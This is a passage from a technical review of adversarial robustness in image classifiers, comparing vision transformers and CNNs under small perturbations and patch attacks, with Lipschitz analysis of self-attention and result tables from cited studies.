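Under AutoAttack, the filter raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-20 with standard training on CIFAR-10 from 12.4% to 55.1%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 83.1%. The robust accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, another compact CNN, rose from 42.2% to 62.3%. These gains are large, but the attack radius was 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. At 1/255, the small alias-free ResNet that Grabinski, Jung and colleagues had trained adversarially had 80.6% robust accuracy and 84.8% clean accuracy. That network is larger than ResNet-20, so the comparison is only rough.

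Suresh and colleagues tested every combination of the three changes under PGD.

| Large kernel | More filters | Max-pooling | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 91.3% | 27.2% |
| no | yes | no | 91.2% | 29.9% |
| no | no | yes | 88.4% | 45.4% |
| yes | no | no | 85.7% | 45.5% |
| yes | yes | no | 86.6% | 40.1% |
| no | yes | yes | 89.7% | 49.9% |
| yes | no | yes | 81.0% | 51.7% |
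| yes | yes | yes | 83.1% | 59.9% |

Max-pooling helps in Suresh and colleagues' experiments, whereas Peng and colleagues improved robustness by removing it from ResNet-50's stem. The two settings differ in almost every respect, including image size, training and radius. Suresh and colleagues' pooling layer also moves one position at a time, so it does not shrink the grid. Moving it two positions at a time made the network even more robust, though one would expect the opposite if aliasing were the main danger.

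The filter shows one sign of gradient masking. In most of the tests on small images, the one-step attack did slightly more damage than 40-step PGD. AutoAttack's lower figures are therefore better to use, but Suresh and colleagues report no attack designed for the filter.

The gain also shrinks on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet (64×64 images), AutoAttack accuracy rose from 24.1% to 28.1%, while clean accuracy fell by almost 9 points. On full ImageNet, Suresh and colleagues found that the filter gave no useful robustness without adversarial training. A better first layer can evidently counter some very small perturbations, but the rest of an ImageNet classifier stays vulnerable.

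### Filters modelled on the visual cortex

VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an ordinary CNN with a first layer that imitates the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), this layer consists of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The filters' settings come from measurements of real neurons and stay fixed during training. Half of the 512 channels imitate "simple" cells and half "complex" cells, and the layer adds random noise resembling the variability of neurons.

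A survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), reports that VOneNet remarkably improved adversarial robustness and outperformed several conventional defences. Such results are hard to judge because of the noise. If the layer's output changes at random, so does the gradient, and an attacker has to average over many runs to find a useful direction. Dapello and colleagues' evidence came from PGD, so it lacks the check of running AutoAttack on a version without noise.

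Researchers also disagree about whether the biology matters. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that it does, and its tests include Tiny ImageNet-C, which measures corruption robustness. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after finding that a wavelet transform (a fixed set of mathematical filters at several scales) combined with Gaussian noise was much more robust than models built with data from primates. Both kinds of front end combine fixed filters with randomness, so the noise could account for much of the apparent robustness.

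## How strongly can self-attention amplify a small change?

The stem passes its tokens, with whatever remains of the perturbation, to the first self-attention layer. That layer computes its averaging weights from the tokens, so how much it amplifies the perturbation depends on them. A convolution, by contrast, is linear, so a given perturbation changes its output by the same amount in every image.

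The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, with both measured here as Euclidean lengths. The local constant is the largest such ratio near one input. For a smooth layer, it equals the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's derivatives, at that input. A matrix's largest singular value, written ‖·‖ below, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

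### The derivative of attention

With the averaging weights now written p, the output for token i is

$$z_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,V x_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij}), \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Suppose each token x_j changes by a small amount δ_j. The output changes because the averaged tokens have changed and because their weights have:

$$\delta z_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,V\delta_j + \sum_j \delta p_{ij}\,V x_j$$

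The sum on the left averages the changes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them unless V stretches it. Strong amplification of a single output has to come from the sum on the right.

Softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Raising the score s_j raises p_j at the rate p_j(1 − p_j) and lowers every other weight p_l at the rate p_j p_l. Written as a matrix, with p for the whole row of weights, the derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Substituting it into the right-hand sum gives

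$$\sum_j p_{ij}\,(Vx_j - z_i)\,\delta s_{ij}$$

This sum is large when token i divides its attention between tokens with very different values Vx_j and the perturbation moves their scores apart. If one token has nearly all the weight, the sum is close to zero, because that token's value is almost equal to z_i and the other tokens have very little weight.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input under every ℓp norm, and the ratios measured in vision transformers with 86 to 632 million weights stayed below 1/2. The amplification in self-attention comes from the multiplications before and after softmax. The score multiplies a change in one token by another token, and the weighted sum multiplies the resulting change in attention weight by a token's value. Doubling the length of every token can therefore quadruple the part of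 the derivative that passes through softmax.

### Three tokens

Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, R and −R, and set Q, K and V to 1. The first token's score with every token is 0, so each gets a weight of 1/3. If the first token moves by δ, its scores with the other two become Rδ and −Rδ, and the derivative of its output is

$$\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac13 + \frac13\bigl(R\cdot R + (-R)(-R)\bigr) = \frac{2R^2}{3} + \frac13$$

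This is 1 at R = 1 and 67 at R = 10, where moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8.

The derivative is large only over a short range of inputs. Once the first token reaches 1, the token at 10 has over 99.9% of the weight, the output is almost exactly 10, and the derivative has dropped to about 0.009. The output always stays within the range of the token values because it is a weighted average of them.

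A token in the flat region may still be vulnerable. When the token is at 1, the gradient is tiny, but moving it to −1 would change the output from 10 to −10. An attack that follows gradients could stall at 1 despite this nearby damaging change, which is gradient masking within a single layer.

### No global constant

In the example, the derivative grows with R², and R can be arbitrarily large, so no single number can limit the layer's sensitivity for all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this for ordinary dot-product attention in general in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. They traced the problem to a token at zero, which gives every other token the same weight however far apart they are.

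Their remedy was to compute scores from the distance between a query and a key instead of their product. A token at zero then gives almost no weight to tokens far away. In the three-token example, the derivative becomes 1.4 at R = 1 and 1.0 at R = 10. The guarantee requires the query and key matrices to be identical, which restricts what the layer can learn. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes another design, whose output never changes by more than the query token does if the other tokens stay fixed.

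The theorem has limited relevance to real classifiers because the tokens that reach an attention layer cannot be arbitrarily long. Pixel values have limits, and transformers normalise each token, usually just before attention, by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. In ViT-B, where a token has 768 entries, this gives every token a length of √768, or about 27.7, before a learned rescaling. The zero token in the example could not arise without that rescaling, although a token whose query is perpendicular to every key would divide its attention just as evenly. With bounded inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists several bounds on it.

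### How the bounds depend on the tokens

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens of length at most R the constant is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n}, \qquad A = \frac{K^\top Q}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For fixed R this grows like √n. Suppose all n tokens give their whole weight to the same token, and V is the identity. A change of length d in that token then changes all n outputs by d, which makes a total change of length √n·d. With the 196 tokens of a standard ViT, that is 14 times the original change, even though no single output has changed by more than d. (A token that captures everyone's attention is also the target of attacks confined to one region.)

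Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs that reach the √n rate. On ordinary text, the constant in the language model BERT grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of n. Cutting an image into 8×8-pixel squares instead of 16×16 gives four times as many tokens, so the constant would double at the worst-case rate and rise by about 41% at the rate seen in BERT. The study did not measure images, however, and on text the constant in the pre-trained GPT-2 could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had longer token vectors.

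Quadratic growth in R is rare. For nearly every arrangement of tokens, lengthening all of them eventually makes each token attend to just one other, and the constant then stays below about ‖V‖√n. The three-token example is an exception because the first token's scores are exactly tied.

A later bound takes the attention weights themselves into account. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the Jacobian J at a given input by

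$$\lVert J\rVert \le \lVert V\rVert\left(\lVert P\rVert + 2\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert A\rVert\,\max_i \lVert \mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\rVert\right)$$

where X is the matrix of all tokens, P the matrix of all weights, and p_i its i-th row. The last factor is 0 when a token attends to only one token, 1/2 when it splits its attention evenly between two, and 1/196 when it attends equally to all 196. The maximum over i means that one token with divided attention is enough to raise the bound for the whole layer.

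Although the attention weights are stable at both extremes, ‖P‖ is 1 if every token spreads its attention evenly and √n if all tokens attend to the same one. Concentrated attention stops the weights from shifting, but it can also copy one token's perturbation into every output, which may be why accounts of its effect disagree.

### What an upper bound can show

*SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives a much cruder bound proportional to n(n + 1), which is 38,612 for 196 tokens. The table applies all three bounds to the three-token example with R = 10.

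| | Value |
|---|---|
| True local constant | 67 |
| Bound of Yudin and colleagues | 134 |
| Bound of Castin and colleagues | 625 |
| Bound of Hu and colleagues | 4,800 |

The middle figure has to hold for any three tokens of length up to 10, which accounts for some of its excess. Yudin and colleagues found that their own bound was the tightest of the three on ViT-L with 5,000 ImageNet images.

An upper bound on amplification can guarantee robustness. If the correct class leads by a margin m, and the difference between two class scores can change by at most L per unit of Euclidean length, no perturbation shorter than m/L changes the label. A loose bound still gives a valid guarantee, but only for very small perturbations. If the bound for each of 12 blocks is twice the true constant, their product is 4,096 times too large, which makes the guaranteed radius 4,096 times too small.

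The true constant may be far smaller than its upper bound, though, so a large bound is not evidence of vulnerability, and a network with a smaller bound than another is not necessarily more robust. Even the exact constant is not enough by itself, because robustness also depends on the margins. In the earlier example, multiplying every class score by 1,000 increases both the constant and the margins 1,000-fold.

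Finding out whether the theory is useful therefore requires experiments that make attention less sensitive and test whether the classifier becomes harder to fool.

### Penalising large weights

Hu and colleagues' bound gets smaller as the largest singular values of Q, K and V decrease. SpecFormer adds the squares of these values for every head and layer to the training loss. The table compares ViT-B (about 87 million weights) with and without this penalty. All networks started from ImageNet weights.

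| Training and data | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 96.5% | 31.9% → 52.9% | 9.1% → 10.4% |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 78.2% → 85.7% | 14.1% → 27.5% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Standard, Imagenette | 98.4% → 99.8% | 52.6% → 58.4% | 11.6% → 20.0% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 82.7% → 87.2% | 52.7% → 52.6% | 48.3% → 48.8% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 61.2% → 54.9% | 30.2% → 27.7% | 26.1% → 22.8% |
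| Adversarial, Imagenette | 91.4% → 89.8% | 67.4% → 64.8% | 64.4% → 62.0% |

PGD used 2 steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 after standard training, and 20 steps at 8/255 after adversarial training. The AutoAttack column is best read separately from the PGD results, because AutoAttack left some smaller networks with higher accuracy than PGD (47.1% against 31.9% for an adversarially trained ViT-S on CIFAR-10), which should not happen at equal radii.

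The penalty's large gains were against two-step PGD, a weak attack. Against AutoAttack, the improvement on the two CIFAR datasets was about one point, and after adversarial training ViT-B did worse with the penalty on two of three datasets. On full ImageNet the penalty had only a slight effect in both settings. Accuracy rose from 10.8% to 11.6% under two-step PGD with standard training, and from 32.4% to 32.6% under 100-step PGD with adversarial training.

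The same experiments include what looks like a more direct test of the theorem. Hu and colleagues also trained three transformers that other groups had designed to be Lipschitz continuous, including one with the distance-based attention of Kim and colleagues. All three did worse than ordinary attention, though they should have done better if ordinary attention's lack of a global Lipschitz constant were a serious weakness. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ordinary ViT-B reached 48.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, the distance-based version 39.8%, and the other two 29.1% and 21.6%.

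Their clean accuracy was also far lower (68.9%, 53.0% and 38.5%, against 82.7%). Hu and colleagues suspect that the constraints limit what the networks can express. Starting from weights trained with ordinary attention may also have reduced accuracy.

### Changing where attention goes

Yudin and colleagues re-tested SpecFormer against their own penalty, JaSMin, which acts on the attention weights rather than on the matrices that SpecFormer penalises. JaSMin penalises a close upper bound on ‖diag(p) − ppᵀ‖, where p is one token's attention weights. This pushes each token to attend either to one token or to very many. A second version favours spreading attention over at least k tokens. The team fine-tuned ViT-B from ImageNet weights with standard training, then attacked it with four-step PGD and with AutoAttack at 2/255, which ran for ten steps, fewer than usual.

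| Data | Penalty | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | none | 91.1% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SpecFormer | 90.1% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin | 88.8% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.1% | 30.3% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| Imagenette | none | 98.0% | 45.0% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| Imagenette | SpecFormer | 98.1% | 45.8% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
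| Imagenette | JaSMin, k = 30 | 97.1% | 48.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| Imagenette | JaSMin, k = 70 | 96.4% | 46.0% | 18.6% | 12.0% |

Most of SpecFormer's advantage disappeared, probably partly because the baseline was stronger. The unpenalised ViT-B was 13 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images here than in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so the original gain may partly reflect a poorly trained comparison network.

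Yudin and colleagues also measured the local constant of the whole network except the stem at each CIFAR-100 test image. SpecFormer's penalty hardly changed the average, although it acts on a bound for this constant. JaSMin lowered the average considerably, and it was also the penalty that clearly improved PGD accuracy. This is the best evidence in this literature that attention's sensitivity contributes to vulnerability.

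The penalties add little robustness at these settings. Even with the better one, a network that classified 88.8% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly had only 3.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. The gains under PGD are harder to interpret, because attention weights that cannot shift also give the attacker smaller gradients.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

Differential attention computes two sets of weights, P₁ and P₂, and averages the values with P₁ − λP₂. Its designers meant the subtraction to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens, much as noise-cancelling headphones remove a background hum. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, examined what it does to a perturbation. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two maps and θ is the angle between them, the gradient of the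 difference satisfies

$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\lVert g_2\rVert^2 - 2\lambda\lVert g_1\rVert\lVert g_2\rVert\cos\theta$$

If two gradients each have length 1 and λ is 0.8, its usual starting value, subtracting λ times the second from the first gives a gradient of length 0.2 when they point the same way and 1.8 when they point in opposite directions. Subtraction therefore cancels most of the effect of a change that shifts both attention maps alike, but amplifies the effect when the maps shift in opposite directions. Opposed gradients were common in the trained networks, especially in those with a single layer.

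Takahashi and colleagues used standard training on small transformers with 1 to 12 attention layers and reported attack success rates (the share of attacks that change the prediction) rather than robust accuracy. With one layer, differential attention was easier to attack than ordinary attention in all their CIFAR tests. With four layers on Tiny ImageNet, PGD attacks at a radius of 1/255 succeeded on 28.2% of images for differential attention and 23.1% for ordinary attention. The rates were level at 2/255, and at 4/255 the rate for differential attention was slightly lower, at 63.2% against 64.9%.

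The formula is less accurate when λ varies. Sensitivity should rise steadily with λ when the gradients are opposed. The table shows how often attacks at 1/255 succeeded against the one-layer CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.0% at the default setting.

| Starting λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 40.7% | 67.7% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 49.6% | 41.6% |

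Attack success peaks at λ = 0.8 and then falls by half, which Takahashi and colleagues attribute to excessive cancellation. Training also adjusts λ, so its starting value only roughly indicates its value in the final network.

The effect of depth is a bigger problem for the Lipschitz account. Adding layers raised the average local Lipschitz constant per layer but made attacks at 1/255 less successful, until the differential networks were more robust than the ordinary ones. At 4/255, attacks succeeded on most images at any depth. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the improvement to repeated cancellation and derive a depth at which differential attention overtakes ordinary attention. However, their bounds for D layers have the form a^D and b^D. If a and b are fixed, the smaller of the two gives the smaller bound at every depth, so the bounds cannot produce a crossover.

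The estimates of the local constant are doubtful because they are based on a layer's response to random noise, which may not resemble its response to the worst direction. In the weighted-sum example at the beginning, random noise moved the score nearly 400 times less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

### Normalising the keys

A key Kx_j with a large norm tends to draw attention from many tokens. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) scales every key to length 1 but leaves the queries unchanged, so the norm of each token's query can still control how sharply its attention is focused. In the three-token example, with the zero token's key left at zero, this changes the derivative from 2R²/3 + 1/3 to 2R/3 + 1/3. At R = 10 the derivative drops from 67 to 7, but it still grows without limit as R increases.

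The next table shows ImageNet results for models that had standard training and were attacked at a stated ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Elliptical attention is an earlier design that gives features different weights when computing attention scores.

| Network (weights) | Attention | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (6 million) | ordinary | 72.5% | 43.7% | 26.6% |
| | QUEST | 73.3% | 45.3% | 27.3% |
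| | elliptical | 71.5% | 46.3% | 27.4% |
| | elliptical with QUEST | 72.5% | 47.3% | 28.5% |
| ViT-S (22 million) | ordinary | 79.6% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| | QUEST | 80.2% | 57.5% | 41.0% |
| ViT-B (87 million) | ordinary | 82.7% | 52.6% | not reported |
| | QUEST | 83.2% | 54.6% | not reported |

The gains are consistent but small. ViT-Ti gains 0.7 points under AutoAttack and 0.8 on clean images, so it may simply be a slightly better classifier. The evidence for improved robustness is stronger for ViT-S, which gains 2.8 points under attack and 0.6 on clean images.

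The absolute accuracy figures look too high. Shao and colleagues' DeiT-S/16, which has the same size and a similar training recipe, had only 1.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.003, which is smaller than 1/255. The attack in the QUEST experiment may have applied its limit after the usual rescaling of pixel values, which would make the real radius about four times smaller. The comparison between ordinary attention and QUEST would still hold, but for perturbations of around 0.001, which are too small for an image file to store.

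Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the gain to attention that covers the object more evenly. *PatchGuard* (2025), which studies anomaly detection rather than classification, reports consistent evidence. It grouped brain scans by how many tokens the last layer attended to, and attacks did less damage in the groups with more widely spread attention. This is a correlation across images, and scans that are easier to judge could also produce broader attention. The correlation is consistent with the derivative, since a token that attends to many others gives each of them little weight.

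### Attention and convolution on the same scale

None of these studies compares the local Lipschitz constant of an attention layer with that of a convolution in similar classifiers. The image experiments compare transformers with each other, and Castin and colleagues took their measurements from language models. The theorem of Kim and colleagues does distinguish the two kinds of layer, because every convolution has a global Lipschitz constant and dot-product self-attention has none. But large filter weights can make a convolution's constant large, and with standard training, both the ResNet-50 and the DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues tested fell to 0% accuracy under perturbations of 4/255.

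The nearest thing to a direct comparison of attention and convolution measures robust accuracy instead. In their stem experiments, Singh and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-S and an isotropic ConvNeXt-S. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the two were level with patchify stems, and the transformer was about 2 points ahead with convolutional stems. If attention amplified perturbations much more than convolution does, the transformer should have been clearly less robust in both cases. However, adversarial training could have suppressed the amplification, and nobody has replaced attention with convolution in the same way under standard training while measuring each layer's constant against the classifier's margins.

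## Does self-attention make a classifier easier to fool with a small patch?

The attacks discussed so far change every pixel slightly. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels in one small region to any values but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Tests usually use a 16×16 pixel square, the size of one ViT token, which covers 0.5% of a 224×224 image.

### How one token can reach all the others

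Suppose a token attends equally to all 196 tokens of an image, giving each a weight of about 0.5%. If an attacker raises one token's score by 5, that token's weight becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 195), or 43%. Raising the score by 10 makes it 99%, so the attention output is almost entirely the value vector of the attacker's token.

To do this across the whole image, the attacker needs one key that scores highly with many different queries. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why such a key can exist. Changing token j by δ changes its score with token i by

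$$\delta s_{ij} = \frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(K\delta)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

In trained transformers, the queries often form a cluster some distance from the keys. Moving one key towards that cluster raises its score with nearly all the queries. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key closer to some queries would take it further from others.

Large weights in Q and K make the attack easier because a smaller change to the token is enough to shift the scores by a given amount. Training produces such weights. In the first layer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrix was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, compared with 0.8 before training. But this value does not predict which network is weaker, since DeiT-B withstood the attacks below better than ViT-B.

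A convolution spreads a patch's influence only to nearby positions. In ResNet-50, a 16×16-pixel square affects a region 6 or 7 positions wide in the 56×56 grid that leaves the stem, and each 3×3 convolution extends that region by one position on every side. After the three blocks of the first stage, the square still affects only about 5% of the grid.

### Matched networks under the same attack

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, and ResNet-18 with the same recipe as DeiT-tiny. They aligned each adversarial patch with the token grid and optimised it for up to 10,000 gradient steps. The table gives each network's fooling rate, which is the share of images it misclassifies out of those that both networks in the pair normally classify correctly. The lower rows give the rates for squares with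 natural damage such as noise and blur.

| Altered 16×16 squares | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 32, natural damage | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96, natural damage | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| All 196, natural damage | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

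The transformers are more robust to naturally damaged patches but much more vulnerable to adversarial ones. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give little weight to a damaged patch but too much to an adversarial one.

Their measurements only partly support this. They computed how strongly each pixel affects the class score and added up the effects inside the adversarial patch, which came to 2.0% of the total in DeiT-small and 0.4% in ResNet-50. The DeiT-small figure is about four times the patch's share of the image area, but 98% of the total lies outside the patch. Their derivation assumes a much stronger concentration, with the attacked token taking nearly all the attention weight.

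### Does the adversarial patch have to fit the token grid?

Gu and colleagues also moved finished adversarial patches without optimising them again. Shifting a patch by one pixel gave fooling rates of about 0.3% on DeiT-small and about 2.5% on DeiT-tiny. Shifting it by 16 pixels, which lines it up with the next token, gave rates of about 8% and about 29%, respectively.

The patchify stem explains this pattern. It projects every square in the same way, so a shift of 16 pixels produces the same token in the next position, apart from the position encoding. A shift of one pixel changes what the stem computes. But adversarial patches made for the ResNets also stopped working after a one-pixel shift, so this fragility is not unique to transformers. Even a shift of exactly one token loses most of the effect, which falls from 61.5% to 8%.

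An attacker who knows the patch's final position can optimise for it. When Gu and colleagues placed token-sized adversarial patches at random, usually out of line with the token grid, the fooling rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%. Aligning the patch with the grid therefore adds about 14 percentage points under this attack. ResNet-50 was still more robust than DeiT-small when the patches weren't aligned.

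Larger adversarial patches hardly need to be aligned with the token grid. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Mingzhen Shao (2023) trained a small network to generate a single pattern meant to make a classifier assign any image to a chosen class, wherever the pattern was placed. Against ViT-B/16, it succeeded on 6.7% of images at 48×48 pixels, 69.6% at 64×64 and 97.1% at 80×80. An 80×80 patch covers 13% of the image and at least 16 whole tokens in any position.

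### How softmax hides the weakness

Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in several transformers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values being averaged. Many of the weights are in a range where softmax barely changes with its input, as in the flat region of the three-token example. PGD therefore mostly changes the values, even where a large shift in the weights would do more damage.

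Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds the scores before softmax to the loss, since these have no flat region. For one attention head, the added term is the average score that the attacked token i* receives from all n queries:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_{j i^*}$$

The attack puts the heads and layers on a common scale and focuses on those that respond most. A variant uses only the query of the class token, the extra token from which the network computes its class scores. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images when this variant runs for 250 steps of PGD on one 16×16 adversarial patch, fixed in the top left corner. With momentum, each step also uses the gradients of earlier steps.

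| Network | PGD | PGD + attention scores | PGD with momentum | Momentum + attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384×384 images | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 19.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 images | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.1% | not applicable | 49.0% | not applicable |

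Targeting the attention scores lowers robust accuracy in every row, by up to 18 points. But momentum, which is not specific to attention, lowered it about as much for ViT-B and far more for both sizes of DeiT. A good part of the robustness measured with plain PGD was therefore due to a weak optimiser.

The clearest demonstration of attention capture comes from DETR, an object detector in which a CNN feeds a transformer. With a ResNet-101 as the CNN, an ordinary attack using a 64×64 adversarial patch, which covered less than 0.64% of the image, lowered the detection score from 54.4 to 31.8. Adding the first attention layer's scores to the attack's loss lowered it to 2.1, and targeting those attention scores alone was equally effective. Lovisotto and colleagues excluded objects mostly covered by the patch, so the drop came from errors elsewhere in the image. The effect was much weaker with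 a ResNet-50, where adding the attention scores to the loss lowered the detection score from 34.9 to 21.0.

### Concentrated and scattered changes

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied how strongly an attacker could change a square patch of an image. They used released DeiT and ResNet models and placed the patch where the attack looked promising in each image. The table gives robust accuracy for one 16×16 patch.

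| Largest change per pixel value | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 64/255 | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| No limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The effect of an attack also depends on how concentrated the changed pixels are. When the attacker could change 0.5% of the pixels, about 250, all within one square, robust accuracy was 7.9% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. When the same number of pixels could be anywhere in the image, it was 3.6% for DeiT-S and 0.2% for ResNet-50. This fits the attention account, since capturing attention should require a large change to one token. However, adding Fu and colleagues' attention term lowered DeiT-B's robust accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%, so the attack didn't have to target attention specifically to work.

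The CNN's weakness to mild changes may be partly due to how it was trained. Gu and colleagues matched the models' training and limited changes within one square to 8/255. They found a fooling rate of 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50, which makes the CNN slightly more robust, whereas Fu and colleagues found it much less robust.

### A stronger search removes most of the gap

All the comparisons above depend on where the adversarial patch goes, and position matters more for CNNs than for transformers. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the transformers changed little. Testing only with a corner patch therefore overstates a CNN's robustness. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNet18, even on images whose main object was in a corner, and suggest that central pixels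 affect more of a CNN's units.

In their 2022 study of architecture components, Croce and Hein tested patches at all 196 positions on the token grid and at 169 positions centred on its intersections, where a 16×16 square covers a quarter of each of four tokens. They ran the attack for 20 steps at each position, then continued with the most promising fifth of each kind for another 480 steps. The attack raised the best wrong class's score relative to the right one's, with automatic step sizes and no attention term. They counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed.

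| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | not reported | 21.9% |

XCiT is a transformer whose attention mixes feature channels instead of tokens. It uses convolutions to pass information between neighbouring tokens. Its small lead under standard training is consistent with the idea that attention between tokens is the source of the vulnerability, but XCiT also differs from DeiT in other ways.

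ResNet-50's drop to 1.2% accuracy shows that a standard CNN has hardly any worst-case robustness to a token-sized adversarial patch. The two designs may still differ in how hard they are to attack, but a test that brings both close to zero can't show that difference. For example, adversarial patches on DeiT-S's token grid raised the loss much more than patches off it, yet both kinds reduced accuracy to 0%.

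The same attack also reduced DeiT-B's accuracy with the patch in the corner to 0%, from 13.1% under Attention-Fool. Saturated softmax weights therefore kept a poorly tuned gradient attack from exposing the weakness, but a better gradient attack exposed it without targeting attention.

Adversarial training changes the ranking. DeiT-S then did best of the three networks in the main comparison, although the models had been trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. Self-attention alone can't explain this, because ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, did equally well. The networks came from different training runs, so differences of a few points are weak evidence about architecture.

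### Augmentation and texture patches

Bai and colleagues reached a different ranking with an attack that pastes textures from a ready-made collection onto the image. The attack used up to four patches covering at most 10% of the image and optimised their patterns. With standard training, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy under this attack and DeiT-S kept 47.7%.

DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 had not, so Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with DeiT's augmentations, one at a time and together.

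| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Accuracy under texture attack |
|---|---|
| none | 19.7% |
| RandAug (random distortions) | 24.3% |
| MixUp (blending two images) | 31.5% |
| CutMix (pasting in part of another image) | 49.1% |
| RandAug and CutMix | 52.4% |
| all three | 48.6% |

Training with CutMix alone was enough to make ResNet-50 more robust to patches than DeiT-S, which makes sense because CutMix trains the network to classify images that contain a rectangle from another image. With ten adversarial patches, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy, 5.6 percentage points more than DeiT-S.

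Augmentation cannot explain Gu and colleagues' result in the same way, because their ResNets were trained with DeiT's full recipe. The two studies are compatible, since with matched augmentation ResNet-50 is more robust to both attacks, slightly so with textures and much more so with freely optimised pixels.

Other training details also affect the fooling rate. When Gu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with weight standardisation, which rescales the filters, the fooling rate was 51.3%. Adding group normalisation, another rescaling method, raised it to 71.1%. This increase is larger than many of the reported differences between CNNs and transformers.

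### Tests from 2025 and 2026

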